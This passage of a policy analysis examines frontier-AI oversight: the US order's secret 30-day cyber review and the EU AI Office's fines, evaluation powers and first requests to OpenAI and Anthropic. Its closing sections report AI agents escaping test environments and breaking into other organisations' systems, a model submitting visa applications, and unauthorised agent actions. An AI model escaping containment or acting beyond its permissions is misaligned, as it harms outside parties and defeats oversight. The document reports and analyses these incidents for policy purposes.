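4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the first partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. Confidentiality, security and intellectual property rules protect whatever the developer hands over.

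The order says that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It does not specify what happens if the reviewers find something alarming. They can share their assessment with the developer, but the order gives them no power to delay a release. Because the test measures only cyber abilities, a model could fall below the threshold and still be good at helping someone make a biological weapon.

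The order does not name CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. Some officials complained that the order had a new group do work that CAISI was already doing.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign a stricter version on 21 May. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump postponed the signing, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (CBS News). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed the 30-day version twelve days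 later, without a ceremony.

The cut shows that well-connected people in the technology industry could weaken even a voluntary scheme within days. It is weaker evidence about what the frontier developers wanted, because several companies had planned to send executives to the May signing, according to PBS, and so were apparently willing to be seen supporting the earlier text. Both versions ruled out compulsory licensing, as Tech Policy Press pointed out, although some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. Developers had therefore avoided the most important restriction before anyone cut the 90 days.

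A voluntary scheme also needs terms that developers will accept. Suppose each day of waiting costs a developer $5 million in sales. A 90-day review would cost it $450 million, a 30-day review $150 million and a 14-day review $70 million. If refusing would cost it $200 million on average, it will join the 30-day scheme but not the 90-day one. The shorter period may have produced more testing, although it leaves testers less time to find problems.

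### A framework for invited companies

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but a White House official would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August officials briefed selected companies. The order had told the agencies to design the framework with developers, but Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day.

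The White House planned to share the framework's details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Much of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and logs record who does. Officials from several agencies share the review. They encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix a serious problem.

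Models whose weights anyone can download are exempt. Officials told the companies at the same briefing that the review might cover these models later, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. The exemption is odd on safety grounds because developers cannot recall published weights.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government released 132 pages that month. These revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In November the administration declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing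 Framework*).

### Which models went through it

The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. But a company could attend a briefing without submitting a model. The best evidence that the government expected submissions is its request that OpenAI and Anthropic let American officials test every new frontier model before the British institute saw it.

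The administration has not publicly identified any model that went through the framework, or any launch that changed because of it. Developers may have fixed flaws that reviewers found, or brought their schedules forward to allow for the 30 days, without disclosing it.

The interventions that visibly restricted models happened outside the framework. In the spring, before the order, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give an early version of Mythos to about 70 more organisations. In the summer the administration temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's models. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called this pattern a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervene case by case without clear rules. A developer that has seen these interventions may join the review mainly to avoid a similar one.

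### Why a developer might still agree

Fear of blame is probably the most durable reason for developers to take part in the review. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, a developer that skipped the review will look much worse than one that went through it. If there is a 5% chance of such a disaster, and having skipped the review would add $1 billion to the developer's losses, the expected cost of skipping is $50 million. That is a third of what the 30-day review costs in the earlier example, so fear of blame would not be enough on its own to persuade a developer that cares only about money.

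Government business could give developers some incentive to take part. In May officials were considering a rule requiring the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local governments use them (Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026)). The June order contains no such rule, but it tells the Department of Homeland Security to help public agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get tools that may include covered models. Officials choosing which models to promote could easily favour the ones they had already tested, although the order does not make testing a condition.

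The trusted partners also matter commercially, because banks and utilities that get a model early may become paying customers. Early access also lets them find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. A developer can choose early users without the government's help, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but it then risks an objection like the one the White House made in the spring. The leaked framework left it unclear who would qualify as a partner, so a developer cannot easily judge the value of this benefit.

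Fear of compulsory review adds less pressure. The order disclaims licensing, and the president had just rejected a 90-day voluntary review as too burdensome. On 29 September, he and the heads of several AI companies signed a White House accord which says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But the steps it lists are internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord sets no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". The new Democratic majority in Congress is more likely to make review compulsory, if it can get a bill past him.

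### What secrecy does to the pressure

Publicity can discourage refusals only if outsiders can identify them. Under the framework, they would need to know that a model exceeded the threshold, that its developer did not offer it for review, and that the developer had no good excuse. The government keeps the threshold and the test secret and has released no list of submissions. Outsiders therefore cannot distinguish a developer that refused from one whose model fell below the threshold or one that went through the review without announcing it.

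In the earlier example, the review costs the developer $150 million and a damaging story costs it $500 million. If the government published a list of participants, refusing might raise the chance of the story by 40 percentage points, an expected loss of $200 million, so the developer would take part. If only a leak could expose the refusal, the increase might be 10 points, an expected loss of $50 million. Even with another $50 million for the risk of blame after a disaster, refusing would cost less than the review. These figures are invented, but the government could raise the expected cost of refusing by publishing a one-page list of participants.

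Secrecy also hurts developers that cooperate. They can say they took part, but the public cannot check what the review involved. Semafor reported industry fears that companies left out of the briefing would not opt in because they knew too little about the scheme. California's SB 53 requires disclosures about outside evaluators, which may give the public a little of the missing information, but a developer could argue that a government review does not count as outside evaluation.

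There are good reasons to keep the questions in a cyber test secret, since attackers could learn from them and a developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold. Neither reason justifies hiding the rules of the process or the names of the participants. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

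The White House, however, does know who refused. Secrecy removes the pressure of public opinion but leaves officials free to apply their own. They can oppose a launch, delay a contract or call a chief executive, and outsiders may never learn whether they did so over safety or something else. CAISI's technical staff might have provided some distance from politics, but in October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, to report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). By November the administration had also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Some people hope the move will bring more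 money and influence, while others fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the industry.

### The dispute over agency threats

Lawyers have long debated whether governments should regulate through informal pressure of this kind. In *Agency Threats* (2011), the law professor Tim Wu defended warning letters, speeches and private meetings in which an agency tells an industry what it will not tolerate. He thought these threats work best when a technology or business model is new and the facts are changing quickly. An agency that writes a binding rule too early may get it wrong and find it hard to change, while one that waits may let a harmful practice become normal. A threat lets the agency act early and change its position easily. Wu found threats much harder to justify in settled industries, where the agency knows enough to write a binding rule.

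Jerry Brito replied in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014) that the same informality lets agencies escape the limits on their power. A formal rule normally requires public notice and a chance to comment, and a company can challenge it in court. Judges generally review only an agency's final decisions, so a company that gives in to a warning may never get to challenge it in court, and the agency can obtain by threat something Congress never authorised it to demand.

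Wu's argument suits frontier AI well. Models' ability to find software flaws changed within months in 2026, so a statute written in 2024 might have measured the wrong thing. The framework is easy to revise, as officials showed when they discussed adding open models on the day they presented it. A 30-day review is also a modest request when the alternative is learning about a model's abilities from an attack.

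But the scheme has nearly every feature that worried Brito. The NSA applies a secret test, and a developer that thinks the agency has misjudged its model cannot appeal. By its own terms, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the result a "de facto licensing regime", and The Next Web argued that secret thresholds and a 30-day preview amount to a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order more mildly, as voluntary with mandatory implications.

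Anthropic's two clashes with the government show that a formal decision gives a company something to challenge in court. The Pentagon had to use a statute and send a letter to exclude Anthropic, so the company could sue, and two courts examined the Pentagon's reasons. The White House made no formal decision that Anthropic could challenge when it asked the company to keep its models from the British.

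Secrecy also weakens Wu's argument. An informal approach should help the government, companies and researchers learn what a good rule would look like, but outsiders can learn little from a process they cannot see. Companies also cannot follow warnings they have not heard. I think the critics are right about this framework, though their objections do not rule out informal review. The government could publish the procedure, the names of participants and a way to contest the NSA's decision, while keeping the test questions secret. That would preserve most of the flexibility Wu valued.

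The administration made a more open threat on 9 October, when its new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, told all AI companies to report incidents involving their models immediately and repair the damage. The group said this was "not optional" but named no penalty for refusing, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers.

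Because the demand was public, every company knew what the government wanted, and journalists can now ask whether a company complied. The demand also came from people with real powers. The group's co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving the public, and Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic. A developer could reasonably expect trouble if it hid an incident, but it could not tell from the statement which law the government would use or what defence the developer would have.

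It is too early to know whether the demand changed anyone's behaviour. Anthropic had prompted it by reporting its own incidents, including one in which a model under test submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The company reported these before the government called reporting compulsory, so the threat did not cause that disclosure.

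## The EU Code of Practice and the fines behind it

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies, including frontier developers, that offer general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in the EU. Companies that neglect these duties can face large fines. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, checks that companies comply. The Code of Practice is a voluntary scheme that describes one way to fulfil the duties, which apply whether or not a developer joins.

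According to a guide to the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, developers must document their models, inform companies that build products on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models "with systemic risk" must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against hackers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

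Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few developers whose models carry systemic risk. Those that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. The Commission judged the Code adequate even though it has no formal performance indicators, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

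### What signing does in law

Accounts of the Code often exaggerate the protection it gives. For example, the law firm RPC wrote in *Navigating the AI Act* (2025) that companies that sign and follow the Code "will be deemed to comply" with the Act. That would amount to a presumption of conformity, under which the Commission would have to accept that a developer following the Code was obeying the law unless the Commission could show otherwise. The Commission's guidelines rule this out, as PYMNTS reported in July 2025.

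A signatory can use the Code to show how it complies with the Act, and the Commission will focus on checking that it follows the Code. The Commission could still find that a developer that followed the Code had broken the Act. Breaking the Code does not automatically lead to a fine either, because the Commission would have to show that the developer had broken the Act itself or obstructed an inquiry. But a developer that has told the AI Office it complies by following the Code would find it hard to explain a missing report.

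The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how the Office treats companies that sign and companies that refuse. The Act's article on fines adds one more difference:

| | Developer that signed | Developer that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | The same | The same |
| How it shows compliance | By following the Code | By reporting its own measures and explaining why they are enough |
| What the AI Office checks | Mainly whether it follows the Code | Whether its own measures fulfil each duty, possibly with more requests for information and model access |
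| If it needs time to carry out a measure | The Office assumed good faith when the Code was new | The Office gave no such assurance |
| If the Commission fines it | Its commitments under the Code count when the Commission sets the amount | The maximum is the same, but it has no Code commitments to count |

The Office suggests that companies that have not signed the Code compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The Code therefore becomes the standard for comparison even for developers that rejected it, much as American auditors began assessing federal agencies against NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework.

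Signatories keep some bargaining power because they can withdraw at any time. The Office must review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any new version. Some may decline if it is much stricter, so the Office has a reason to keep the Code acceptable to them.

### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which make some of the most capable Chinese models, are not listed.

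Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. If he is right about the scope, refusing is a sensible way to avoid extra obligations. But Meta must still assess and reduce the risks of any model that reaches the systemic-risk level, and persuade the Office that its own methods are good enough.

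Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)), so it must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. The company said that parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)). Google signed the whole Code but warned that the Act could have unintended consequences.

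xAI's choice suggests that the safety chapter was not the main obstacle, at least for that company. The signatures are weaker evidence that the Code made anyone safer. Most of the frontier developers that signed had already promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so part of the Code asked for work they were doing anyway. Signing also cost little and promised an easier relationship with the Office.

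### A year of duties without penalties

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For that year the AI Office was itself an oversight body without usable sanctions. Unlike the British institute, however, it was due to gain them on a date that developers knew. That date was already law, so no new bill was needed. European carmakers, by contrast, had ten years to meet their promise on emissions, with no law already set to take effect at the end of that period.

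The Office spent the year receiving information from developers and holding what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with them. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these talks were meant to improve how developers assess and reduce systemic risks, and most of the relevant companies had signed the Code and were carrying it out. The document does not identify any case in which a developer added a test, repaired a safeguard or postponed a release because of the talks.

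The year is therefore decent evidence that the threat of fines from a set date gets companies to take part, but we can learn little from it about what they do once they have. Any improvements would be hard to attribute to that threat, because California's SB 53 took effect in the middle of the same year and requires many of the same documents.

Developers also had some reason to doubt that the date for general-purpose models would hold. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that has since delayed the Act's main rules on high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The amendments did not change the date for general-purpose models, so a company that had put off its preparations in the hope of a similar delay would not have got one.

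When its formal powers took effect, the Office said that "in one important way, nothing changes". It would continue the dialogues, possibly more intensively, and use the powers if talking was not enough. Ayres and Braithwaite likewise thought a regulator should begin with dialogue.

Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers do not have to retrain these models if retraining is not feasible, but they must disclose and justify any missing information, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The exemption will probably matter little for closed frontier models, which companies replace every few months, but more for older downloadable models, which people can keep using indefinitely.

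### From a request for documents to a recall

The Commission's powers form a fairly complete enforcement pyramid. The European Commission's *Article 91* sets out the lowest level, the power to request information. The Commission can ask for the documents the Act requires and for anything else it needs to judge whether a developer complies. In each request, it must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. Lawyers may reply for a developer, but the developer remains responsible for what they say.

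If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, without first showing that the developer's answers fell short. It has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and can appoint independent experts to do the work.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. The European Commission can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did. This is more than OpenAI gave any of its four outside assessors in November 2026, despite Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access". The power to have logs switched off also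 addresses a problem that voluntary testers cannot solve by themselves, which is that a developer can learn how to pass the tests by watching them.

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to add safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Act calls these steps requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

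A developer can avoid such an order by offering, during talks with the Office, to fix the problem. The Commission can then accept the offer, make it legally binding and close the matter. This may be the most useful step in the pyramid for safety, because the offer would concern a specific risk and be enforceable, unlike the vague public promises made at the White House and Seoul. If the developer later broke its commitment, the Commission could reopen proceedings.

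Fines are slow, so the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in an emergency. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, the Commission can order these measures on the basis of an apparent breach, even before it opens formal proceedings. They can include keeping a model off the market, which might let the Commission act before a dangerous release instead of penalising the company years afterwards. A developer could argue in court that the Commission exceeded its powers, since the Act required it to write procedural rules for fines and does not itself mention interim measures. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it restrict a model.

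### What a fine could cost

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

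The EU AI Act sets the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover, for withholding information or refusing access to a model as for other breaches. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) instead gives a cap of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for these refusals. Under a 1% cap, a developer with revenue of $50 billion might refuse an evaluation and risk a $500 million fine, because letting the testers in could expose a breach that carries a fine of up to $1.5 billion. Under the single 3% cap, refusing would not lower the maximum fine it faces.

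Fast-growing companies benefit because the maximum fine is based on the previous year's turnover. If the same developer had earned only $15 billion the year before, its maximum fine would be $450 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, benefits less because most of its revenue is long established. Christoph puts its maximum fine above €9 billion. A company that makes most of its money from advertising can therefore owe far more than its AI models earn in Europe.

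A fine could be much smaller than the maximum and would take time to impose. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Once fined, the developer can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, although the court can also increase it. The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and its investigative steps can restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

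In the compliance inequality, delay reduces *L*, the loss the developer weighs. Suppose complying costs $100 million and the fine would be $500 million. If the developer had to pay the fine at once, it would comply if refusing raised the chance of the fine by more than 20 percentage points. If it expects to pay four years later and discounts future money by 20% a year, the fine is worth only about $240 million today, and it would comply only if refusing raised the chance by more than about 41 points. A company that is short of cash and racing its rivals might well use a discount rate that high.

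Losing the European market would hurt the developer sooner than a fine, because the losses would begin on the first day. If a fifth of its $50 billion revenue came from the EU, two months without those sales would cost about $1.7 billion, more than the maximum fine. An order against one model would cost less if customers could switch to an older model from the same company, but it could cost more if they switched to a competitor and stayed there.

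### How the Scientific Panel borrows these powers

The Scientific Panel can start this process, though it cannot impose sanctions or compel a developer to do anything. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk and should carry the extra duties.

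The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) and the Act set out the procedure:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert, which they can do without waiting for the AI Office to ask.
2. At least a simple majority of the panel approves it, which means 31 of the 60 members.
3. The panel sends the Office its reasons, the relevant facts and a contact at the developer.
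4. The Office decides within two weeks whether to request information, evaluate the model or request measures. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert.

An alert does not oblige the Office to investigate, although the Act's explanatory text says alerts can "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (European Commission, *Recital 163*). The two weeks also do not begin until the Office considers the alert complete. But the Act specifically mentions alerts as a reason to evaluate a model, and it would be awkward for the Office to dismiss a warning that most of its expert advisers had approved.

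The panel can also use the Commission's power to request information. If a third of its members agree, the member in charge of a task can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The Office can refuse if it thinks the request is unnecessary or disproportionate. A developer that ignores the Commission's request can face a fine, which gives the panel more leverage than the UK AI Security Institute has when a developer declines to answer a question.

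A majority vote protects developers from the worries of a few experts, but it makes the panel slow to act on an ambiguous warning, because sixty people with other jobs may take weeks to agree. The panel has shown that it can meet about current events, though. According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents, whether humans can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

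Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the Office about its developer, and national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers. People who work with a developer can report a possible breach through a whistleblower tool, which PPC Land describes as the only anonymous route. That tool could matter most for unreleased models, because employees may know of a failed test long before any outside body does.

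### Evidence from institutes outside the EU

The British and American testing institutes have no formal right to issue an alert, but they could supply evidence for one. The panel can use information it gathers on its own initiative, so it could cite a published test. It can also hold hearings if at least three members ask, and invite outside experts to give evidence. Up to a fifth of its members can come from outside the EU and its close partners, and the first panel includes British, American and Canadian experts.

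Evidence like the UK AI Security Institute's report on the 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents could help the panel. The report named the models, described the tests and came from a body with unusual access. The panel would still have to explain why the behaviour mattered for people in the EU, because the institute had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. A test of the version customers can buy would make a stronger case.

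Developers might stop sharing models with the institute if it passed evidence to a foreign regulator, because they would know that speaking frankly to it could lead to an EU fine. The Tony Blair Institute had a similar fear, that British testers would lose companies' trust if they became regulators. The testers could reduce the risk by telling developers in advance which findings they would pass on, or by passing on only published results.

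Models that anyone can download raise fewer difficulties, because developers cannot withdraw the institutes' access to them. The Act's exemptions for free and open-source models do not apply to those with systemic risk, so evidence about DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models could be directly relevant if the companies offer them in the EU. CAISI, the American institute, might be willing to share such evidence. It seems much less likely to help the EU investigate American companies while its senior officials are taking jobs in the White House.

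Shared test methods would make such evidence easier to use. Christoph points to an international network on AI measurement that links the EU with countries such as Britain, Japan and the United States. If its members agree on how to test a model for a particular danger, a developer will find it harder to dismiss a foreign result by calling the test odd.

### Whether developers should believe the threat

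The AI Office may not have enough staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small and says qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer. He cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus has also given the Office more work, including supervising AI products that developers build on their own models.

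The independence rules could worsen the shortage of evaluators. When the Commission chooses an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The people best able to test frontier models often learned how by working with the companies that make them. The rule addresses a real conflict of interest and does not automatically exclude these people, but a developer could use such a contract to challenge an evaluator's independence.

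Litigation is another reason for doubt, because developers can afford to contest the Act's many uncertain terms. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers already dispute how far the Act reaches. It will be much easier to prove that a company failed to hand over a document than that it assessed a risk badly. The Commission's threat to punish obstruction is therefore more believable than its threat to punish poor safety work, even though the maximum fine is the same.

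The American government may also try to protect its companies. When the Commission confirmed the Code in August 2025, the Trump administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). A large fine on an American developer could become part of a trade dispute in which European carmakers or farmers have more to lose than the AI Office. The Commission both imposes the fines and negotiates trade for the 27 member states, so its officials would be well aware of that risk.

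Ordering a popular model off the market would also put European companies at a disadvantage, because they would lose it while their competitors elsewhere kept using it. A developer could launch later in the EU, or not at all. The Act covers only developers that place a model on the EU market, so, like a British law, it probably could not have compelled access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Europe.

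There is still good reason to take the threat seriously, because the Commission enforces these duties itself and a developer cannot look for a lenient national regulator. Christoph contrasts this with the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce with uneven resources and results. Centralisation also gives developers a single office to lobby, but they cannot avoid that office by moving their European headquarters.

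The Commission has also used similar powers against large American companies. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. The Commission issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, two years after opening that case.

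Christoph argues that the early proceedings made platforms take the law more seriously, although he offers no measurements to support this. The record suggests that a frontier developer would face questions quickly but that a fine would take longer. Questions can also put pressure on a developer, because they occupy senior staff, may worry investors, and create a record that the Commission can use later.

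The threat of fines will improve safety only if the Office asks for the right things. If officials judge developers by the volume of their documentation, developers can satisfy them by writing more, and Christoph warns that the system could produce paperwork with little useful information about danger. The power to examine a model directly is the best protection against this, but it also needs the most expertise. The Office could start with a few evaluations of serious risks and use information requests for the rest.

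Developers may soon have better evidence of the Office's intentions than a comparison with social media. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that on 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies about AI agents that had hacked other companies, and that formal investigations could begin that month.

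## The EU AI Office's first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had likewise entered the systems of three other organisations. The AI Office's power to demand answers and impose fines took effect on 2 August, days after the second disclosure. These are the first cases in which the public can watch the Office move from talks to legal demands.

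### From private notice to formal questions

A Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before telling the public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The official did not rule out a more formal response.

The Commission had begun sending formal requests by August, although later press accounts date the first ones to October. In the last week of August, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview that the Commission had just used its new powers for the first time (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She said that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety, but that others had not because the Commission had already been talking closely with them. She named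 no companies. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules.

In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). She told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, according to Constantin.

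These match what she had told Euractiv in August, so she was probably describing the same requests. The security questions are about whether a model could break out of its environment and whether a person or an AI could steal it. The monitoring questions are about models already in public use. The external evaluation questions are about how much access developers give outside evaluators and what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations.

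The AI Office's questions about evaluators could help testing bodies that cannot impose sanctions. A developer that ignores a fix recommended by the UK AI Security Institute faces no legal consequences in Britain, but it may now have to explain that decision to the AI Office, which can fine it for a false answer.

Press reports connect the requests more closely to the summer's incidents than Virkkunen did in Dublin, where she named neither company. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating both companies over the hacks. It also reported that both had voluntarily handed over documents that the Office judged insufficient.

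By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. A spokesperson said the new questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the exchange.

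Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the formal proceedings could open in December but might slip to January. The Commission confirmed only the requests for information, according to Stanciuc, and as of 6 December it had not announced proceedings or a finding against either company.

### How far up the pyramid the Office has gone

| Step | Place on the enforcement pyramid | What a developer risked by refusing |
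|---|---|---|
| Private notice and voluntary documents, from July | Persuasion, at the base | The Office's goodwill, but no fine before 2 August |
| Formal information requests, from late August | A first legal demand, comparable to a warning letter | A second request, then a fine for failing to answer |
| Further questions about the incidents, by November | The same level, with more specific questions | The same |
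| Formal proceedings, possible from December | The start of a case that could end in a penalty | A decision made without the developer's evidence |
| Testing by the Office, orders to restrict a model, and fines | The upper levels, with no public sign of use so far | Up to 3% of turnover, or access to the EU market |

So far, the Office's approach is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. It began with dialogue, moved up one level when the answers reportedly fell short, and asked narrower questions before considering a formal case. The reported preparations for proceedings came about four months after its powers took effect, which is quick for a regulator.

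The formal power made answers compulsory. Virkkunen had said before August that information requests "and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. A company that discloses voluntarily chooses which incidents to describe, but when the Commission formally asks how many there were, the company must include the ones it left out or risk a fine for an incomplete answer.

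The Commission still has to decide whether to believe the replies. Uuk describes an open letter from the policy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories objected that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow the requests with the remaining enforcement steps, up to fines and removal from the market. Verification would need staff, and Pisonero Hernández reported that only 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety.

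The companies' replies are confidential, so the public cannot yet tell whether the formal questions produced anything the companies would not have handed over anyway. The public also cannot tell whether the questions made anyone safer, because the embarrassing incidents had given both companies strong reasons to improve their containment, and American officials were pressing them too.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

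The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Both companies' incidents happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests. He thought it a stretch to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) covers his argument and the Commission's reply in more detail.

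That reply came from an anonymous official, who said the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but it is less convincing as an interpretation of the existing one. Under the Act, placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business. A developer whose agent breaks into another company has affected that company but has not supplied it with anything. The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, so the exception is unlikely to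 cover an accident.

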